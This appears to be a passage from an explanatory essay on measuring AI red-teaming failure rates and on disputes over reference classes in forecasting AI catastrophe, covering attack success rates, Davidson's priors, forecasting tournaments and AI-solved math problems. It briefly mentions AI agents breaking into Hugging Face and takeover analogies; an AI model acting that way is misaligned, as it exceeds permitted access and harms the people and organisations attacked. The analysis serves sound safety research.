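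In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the system found more failures overall for every model they compared than replaying existing test prompts did. They warn that its failure rates do not estimate how often failures occur in real use. Suppose two categories are equally common in use, and a model fails on 10% of prompts in the first and 1% in the second. Its average failure rate across the two is 5.5%, but a search that spends 90% of its tests on the first category would find a rate of 9.1%.

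In this simple case, the red team can correct the figure by restoring each category's true weight. A more general correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, divides each observation by the probability that the search would select it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that ecologists use it when they search more intensively near places where they have already found a species, and recommends developing similar corrections for software testing. Böhme found that the bias in fuzzing is large at the start of a campaign and shrinks as discoveries slow down.

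Correcting the balance between categories isn't enough if the prompts within them also change. In a study for *AILuminate*, the company PRISM Eval refined its attack prompts, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Nobody knows how likely an ordinary user is to write such a prompt, so there is no obvious weight to give it. The measured failure rate also depends on which models act as attacker and judge. When Zhang and colleagues tested Kimi K2.6 with 49 such pairings, the rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%.

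The correction is easier when the prompt stays fixed and only the model's response varies. A tester can then draw responses from an altered model that misbehaves more often, using importance sampling as in accelerated driving tests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 reweighted samples gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones for most requests. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original model produces. This method estimates the failure rate for one prompt, so a red team would still need to know how common that prompt is.

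### How laboratories and institutes set priorities

There is no agreed list of harms to guide these choices. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, reports that several leading laboratories use the MLCommons taxonomy as a reference point, but many organisations still rely on their own categories. Existing benchmarks for AI agents also cover risks unevenly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates their coverage as high for tool misuse and low for risks from the agent's wider environment.

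*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on practice, with a review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. In one early exercise, Anthropic simply asked people to make the AI behave badly, whereas Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute named a risk area and its subcategories in their 2025 competition. Some organisations publish their full instructions, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and some reports don't describe them at all. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a red team found no failures of some kind or never looked for them. The review covers instructions, so it doesn't show how much money or time each organisation spent on each harm.

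In an experiment, Feffer and colleagues also rewrote five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK institute, to name a harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were "physical harm", "loss of life", and loss of life with an emphasis on making a particular poison. An AI attacker then used the instructions to attack five openly available models.

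| Harm named | Broad category | Subcategory | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

The figures are shares of attacks that succeeded. The differences were larger for some models. Against GLM-5.2, the success rate for physical harm was 13.9% with the broad instruction and about 5% with either narrower one. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids. The narrower instructions also cover different harms, so the columns partly compare those harms rather than different ways of describing the same one.

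Changing the kind of harm typically shifts the odds of success by an estimated factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Both figures are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models. But they support the conclusion that a red team's coverage is largely "a design decision", and that a success rate means little without the instructions that produced it. A more capable attacker produced the same overall patterns with higher success rates.

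Automated methods can suggest categories that nobody listed, but people still have to make choices. For *AILuminate*, a clustering program sorted the prompts into 13 groups by meaning, and a language model named them. The model gave two of the names, violent crimes and intellectual property, to two groups each. If a red team divided its effort equally among the groups, each of those hazards would get 15% of it instead of 8%. The program used k-means, which requires someone to set the number of groups or a rule for choosing it, and a different number would have changed how the effort was divided.

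## Disputes over reference classes in AI forecasting

To judge whether AI will cause a catastrophe, forecasters look for past events that resemble one, and they have argued since at least 2008 about which events those are. They rely on comparisons because no such catastrophe has happened yet and they can't run more tests, as a red team can when it doesn't know how often a model fails.

### The outside view

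In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook for Israeli schools. The members, including an expert on curricula, predicted that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the textbook.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "inside view" for a forecast that starts from the details of the case. A forecaster who takes the outside view ignores those details and "focuses on the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar", in the words of an early paper quoted in Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021).

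Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting:

1. Collect finished projects similar to the planned one. The class has to be large enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, which is the trade-off behind Reichenbach's advice.
2. Work out how often those projects went over budget, and by how much.
3. Raise the new project's budget until the risk of exceeding it is one the client will accept.

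An early application, in 2004, concerned a tram line in Edinburgh with a basic cost estimate of £255 million. In Flyvbjerg's data, a fifth of rail projects had gone over budget by 57% or more, so the city needed about £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The corresponding overrun for road projects was 32%, so anyone who classed the tram line with roads would have asked for only £337 million.

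Experiments support the outside view for everyday tasks. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply estimated a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline, so a prediction based on that experience would have been correct.

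### Hanson, Yudkowsky and "reference class tennis"

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson applied the outside view to all of history and identified a few rare transitions to much faster growth.

| Growth mode | Approximate start | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size) | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
| Human hunters (population) | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
| Farmers (population) | 4700 BC | 860 years |
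| Industry (economy) | 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now |

Hanson projected that in the next growth mode the economy would double every week or two. Growth sped up by factors of about 150, 270 and 57 in the table's three jumps, and repeating one of them would give a doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Either result would be extraordinary, but both are based on only three past jumps, and the table mixes brain size, population and economic output.

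Hanson also warned readers to "expect to hear excuses why the next singularity is also an exception". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, instead expected a single AI system to improve itself so quickly that it would far outpace the rest of the world. The two debated this at length, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published their exchange as a book.

In the 2010 post, Yudkowsky objected that anyone can pick a class to suit a conclusion, and called this "reference class tennis". A LessWrong user called taw had grouped belief in an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, a class with a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky could reply by grouping self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, after which very little stayed the same. Whatever happens, someone will be able to name a class from which it could have been predicted.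 They could compare a local AI takeoff to the origin of life, a speedup of the whole economy to the start of farming, and no change to the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel.

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for predicting when students will finish homework, where a forecaster is "drawing another ball, at random, from the same barrel". The students' next essay is about as similar to their past essays as those are to one another, and presumably the same habits delay each one. Farming and self-improving software are not similar in this way, and the same causes do not drive both. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes, even if this gave only "weak, vague predictions".

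In the comments, Hanson replied that the 2008 projection was one small part of a much longer argument and that he had never meant it to end the discussion. He saw the two views as ends of a continuum and thought the real issue was how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. Yudkowsky relied on concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement", so Hanson asked what details those terms leave out and how well other people had predicted with them.

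Yudkowsky is right that experiments on homework don't show that three past growth spurts are a good guide to AI. But a student's detailed plan for an essay is also a causal story, and its predicted finish date was off by nine days. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had a large set of similar cases on which to test his method.

Hanson also reached a very different forecast from another reference class. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he compared the AI boom of the time with earlier booms and estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away. This doesn't contradict his other forecast, because it concerns when a transition will come, while the other concerns how fast growth will be afterwards. But readers who knew only one forecast would get quite different impressions of what the outside view implies, depending on which one they knew.

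### How the term came to cover other arguments

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster now at the AI Futures Project, had been enthusiastic about the outside view before writing *Taboo "Outside View"*. The post opens with someone's remark that people must use the outside view to understand AI takeoff because nobody has seen one. Kokotajlo replied, "That's exactly backwards." The method works best when there are many past cases.

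Kokotajlo listed eight things that people had called the outside view. Besides reference class forecasting, they included extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, adjusting for a suspected bias and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. A forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra appeared on both this list and the list for the inside view. Kokotajlo estimated that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class. He argued that the rest benefited from the scientific credibility of reference class forecasting, and that the term had become "an applause light and a smokescreen for over-reliance on intuition".

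Kokotajlo still recommended using each method on the list where it fits, but calling it by its own name. A later reviewer of the post thought a permanent ban on the term went too far and suggested asking people what they mean. Another found the old labels useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder advice very sensible but stood by the ban.

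Using a more specific name than "the outside view" makes it clearer what kind of claim someone is making. "The outside view says catastrophe is unlikely" sounds like a statistical finding, while "this sounds like science fiction to me" may be reasonable to say but clearly isn't one.

### The chance of catastrophe in four classes

Four proposed reference classes give the rough answers below to the question of whether AI will kill most of humanity this century. The figure for technologies uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. By this rule, after $n$ cases without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the next case is $1/(n+2)$.

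| Reference class | Record | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | No catastrophe on this scale in 20 cases, or in 1,000 | 4.5%, or 0.1% |
| Industrial accidents | Many deadly accidents, none on this scale | Close to 0% |
| Species that met more capable ones | About 20% to 90% of large-mammal genera lost, depending on the continent | 20% to 90% |
| Predictions of doom | None has come true | Close to 0% |

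The best argument for classing AI with new technologies is that companies build it, customers decide whether to use it, and governments can regulate it after something goes wrong. But the estimated risk of human extinction varies 45-fold depending on whether the forecaster counts 20 technologies on the scale of electricity or 1,000 notable inventions. Humanity's survival of every past technology is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction. And no earlier technology could make plans and carry them out, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

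Industrial accidents resemble the break-ins at AI companies more closely, because both often involve a misconfigured system and safeguards that fail together. They also happen fairly regularly. The world's nuclear power stations have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with major meltdowns at three sites (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima). With about 440 reactors operating, that rate would mean one such accident every 15 years. By this analogy, a serious AI accident in the next few decades is very likely, but one that kills most people is not. The analogy is weakest on scale, because a reactor fire stays in one place and does not adapt to attempts to put it out, whereas copies of one AI model can run in thousands of places with the same flaw.

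The third class contains the clearest examples of what happens when a more capable agent arrives. After people reached Australia, nearly 90% of its genera of large mammals died out. North America lost about 70%, and Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside people, lost about a fifth. Climate change probably contributed in some places. But these animals had not designed the newcomers and couldn't test them or switch them off. The class also leaves out rats and dogs, which have thrived among people.

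A forecaster can also look for a trend within a reference class. Hanson suggested that earlier contacts between peoples were the obvious guide to contact with aliens. Yudkowsky asked why one should not extrapolate a trend from those contacts, in which they grew more peaceful as technology advanced.

Past predictions of doom are a reason not to trust confident prophets, but their failure rate is partly guaranteed because nobody would be alive to count a correct prediction of human extinction. This reference class also mixes religious prophecy with arguments from evidence. In Hanania's interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson uses a broader class of small groups that hold an unlikely-sounding view and develop it in great detail, such as people who believe the September 11 attacks were an inside job. Most such groups are wrong, but the early supporters of continental drift,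 who turned out to be right, would have belonged to the same class.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most careful attempt to use several reference classes at once. It estimates when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. One of its reviewers was Alan Hájek, who argued that the reference class problem affects every account of probability.

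Davidson starts with Laplace's rule and treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial. After 64 failures by the end of 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 the chance of success was 50% in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Changing only the trial length, from a year to a month, raises the 91% to 99%.

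Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, $1/N$. After $n$ failures, the estimated chance of success on the next trial is

$$E(p) = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Here $v$ is the number of "virtual successes", which determines how much the forecaster learns from failure. A high $v$ makes the estimate fall slowly, which suits someone who was already confident about how hard the task is. Laplace's rule is the case where $N = 2$ and $v = 1$.

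If $v$ is 1, the chance of AGI in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 has a simple form. The chance of failing every year is

$$\frac{N+63}{N+64} \times \frac{N+64}{N+65} \times \dots \times \frac{N+78}{N+79} = \frac{N+63}{N+79}$$

so the chance of success is $16/(N+79)$. Davidson uses four reference classes to choose $N$.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% |
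| Major technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

Estimates from the first class alone range from 0.5% to 12%, a wider spread than the differences between the classes. Choosing a class is therefore only part of the problem, since forecasters can also interpret the same class in very different ways. Davidson considers the first class the most relevant and the class of conjectures the least relevant, although conjectures have the best data. Davidson also concedes choosing these four classes because they yielded usable constraints, even though more relevant ones were available.

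The estimate also depends on when the trials start and what counts as a trial. If they start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, the estimate drops to about 0.2%. Davidson considers that figure misleading because technology now advances much faster than it did in ancient times. If a trial is a percentage increase in the computing power used for AI instead of a year, the central estimate rises from 4% to 15%. Davidson's final estimate combines several versions and is 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

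The method's main weakness is that new evidence barely changes its estimate. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimated chance of AGI in the next year was 1 in 364 at the end of 2020. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, it will be 1 in 370. The formula treats six years of very rapid progress as six failures because it counts only whether AGI has arrived. Davidson acknowledges this and offers the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust with other evidence.

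### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups: experts on the various risks, and superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about AI. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, The Economist reported medians of 12% for experts and 2.1% for superforecasters. Debate barely narrowed the gap. One plausible reason is that superforecasters relied more on base rates, and human extinction has a base rate of zero.

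By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. These included four questions on AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
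| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts' view over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from faster progress in language models, so they are closer to one observation, which would favor the experts' view by perhaps 2 or 4 to 1.

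On climate technology, forecasters made the opposite error and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts did in all six cases, so their forecasts were more accurate than the experts' on climate technology and less accurate on AI.

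Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This is good evidence for simple outside views, but only on questions like these, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

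The institute found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views of long-term risk, so the results so far don't help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They contrast this with treating AI as "akin to a separate species". The disagreement is thus partly over whether AI belongs in the first or the third class in the table of catastrophe estimates.

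Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean minor or predictable. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compared the scale of AI's effects to the industrial revolution. On this view, AI is like electricity in that its economic effects arrive slowly, because people first have to develop products and reorganize their work. Narayanan calls the framework a sort of causal model, so it relies on more than an analogy.

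The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of that model's claims: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to AI progress, that superintelligence is a meaningless or impossible idea, and that people can control AI safely without aligning it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is correct. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a November 2026 talk to educators, Watters, a critic who doesn't expect superintelligence, objects to the label "normal" itself.

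Narayanan had conceded in the July talk that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance if AI systems start to improve themselves in a rapid cycle. By November there was some evidence on this point. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence for it. If "acceleration" means the extra year's worth of progress, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth in that year without AI's help.

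Each side can use this result. One can point out that the history of electricity has no close parallel to a company whose AI doubles the pace of its own progress. The other can point out that Claude was already writing 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May, yet progress had only doubled.

Narayanan made an argument of the second kind in a note on Anthropic's chart of how much of its research it had automated. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need people, and the benefits for users remain unclear. Narayanan admits that AI research may turn out differently, but he would expect the same pattern by default. Software development is a closer match to AI research than electricity is, but it is a single case, observed for a year.

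The exception for a discontinuity also needs a definition. Without one, a defender of the framework could count any failed prediction as the discontinuity, much as Waymo's repaired fault could never recur because any later incident counted as a different type. Narayanan and Kapoor could prevent this by stating how much AI research would have to speed up before they gave up the comparison with electricity.

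### When a stable record breaks

Mathematics shows how quickly a good reference class can become useless. In 2014 researchers collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia, with the dates they were proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that the data closely fit a half-life of about 100 years, which means an open conjecture had roughly a 1 in 145 chance of being resolved in any given year. This was an excellent record by the usual standards, with many cases, a long history and a simple pattern.

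*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2, 2026) ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had recently been resolved in six months. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were resolved between 1992 and 2025. One of the 2026 results was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with internal Claude models on November 20.

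| Forecast for six months | Problems resolved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Half-life of 100 years | 0.3 |
| Average for 1992–2025 | Fewer than 0.5 |
| Best earlier year, repeated | 2 |
| Actual | 32 |

If problems were solved independently at the rate of the best earlier year, the chance of 32 or more solutions in six months would be less than one in $10^{26}$. That number mainly shows that the old assumptions no longer held. The record reflected how fast human mathematicians solved problems, and in 2026 AI systems began solving them too. More data from before 2026 would have made the old estimate more precise but no better as a forecast.

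Forecasts based on the new record also depend on the choice of reference class. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI published full or partial results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model, a success rate of about 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. Someone predicting how many of next year's problems AI will solve could start from 6%, 9%, 32% or 45%, and the model attempting them will probably be better.

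It is easy to choose a better reference class after the event. Games in which AI overtook the best human players would have led forecasters to expect a sudden change, and djbinder compares mathematicians' shock to that of professional Go players. But in 2022, even the experts in the tournament gave only an 8.6% chance to an Olympiad gold medal by mid-2025, which is a much easier achievement.

### Averaging, advance commitment and causal models

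When reference classes conflict, Davidson averages over them. Davidson gives each version of the forecast a starting weight, then lowers the weight of those that had made AGI by 2020 seem likely. In the tournament, taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. But that averages different people's errors on the same question, which differs from averaging over reference classes that may all be wrong.

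The result also depends on the list of classes. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to 1% for new technologies, 0% for industrial accidents, 50% for displaced species and 0% for predictions of doom. The average chance of catastrophe is 13%. Removing the species class lowers the average to 0.3%, while splitting it instead into large mammals and extinct human relatives, both at 50%, raises the average to 20%. The median of the original four is 0.5%. Partial pooling can't set the weights either, since it needs data on how much the classes differ, and nobody has observed the outcome for AI.

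An average may also be a poor basis for decisions, because a plan halfway between two forecasts might suit neither future. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent.

Naming the class in advance would prevent the tennis that Yudkowsky described, in which each player picks a class once the outcome is known. The commitment would be useful only if it included the rule for counting cases and the observations that would make the forecaster abandon the class. A forecaster could still commit to a badly chosen class, and judging whether someone chooses well takes a series of questions. The tournament's first 38 answers came within about three years, but its questions about extinction run to 2100.

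Causal models address the problem seen in the mathematics record. A forecaster who asked why conjectures took a century to resolve would have found that few people can work on them and that each attempt takes years. Neither reason applied once AI systems could make thousands of attempts at a few hundred dollars each, and the forecaster could have seen this before anyone counted the results. Similarly, a clean safety record that depends on models' limited capabilities can end as they become more capable.

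But people also trust their causal models too much, as the students did with their essays, and most of the tournament's forecasters would have done better by extending a trend. The two methods work best when the forecaster starts with the frequency in the best available class, then names the specific cause that makes the new case different, and says in advance what else should be observable if that cause is real. Hanson could then ask for the track record of the concepts involved, and Yudkowsky could ask whether the same forces are still at work.
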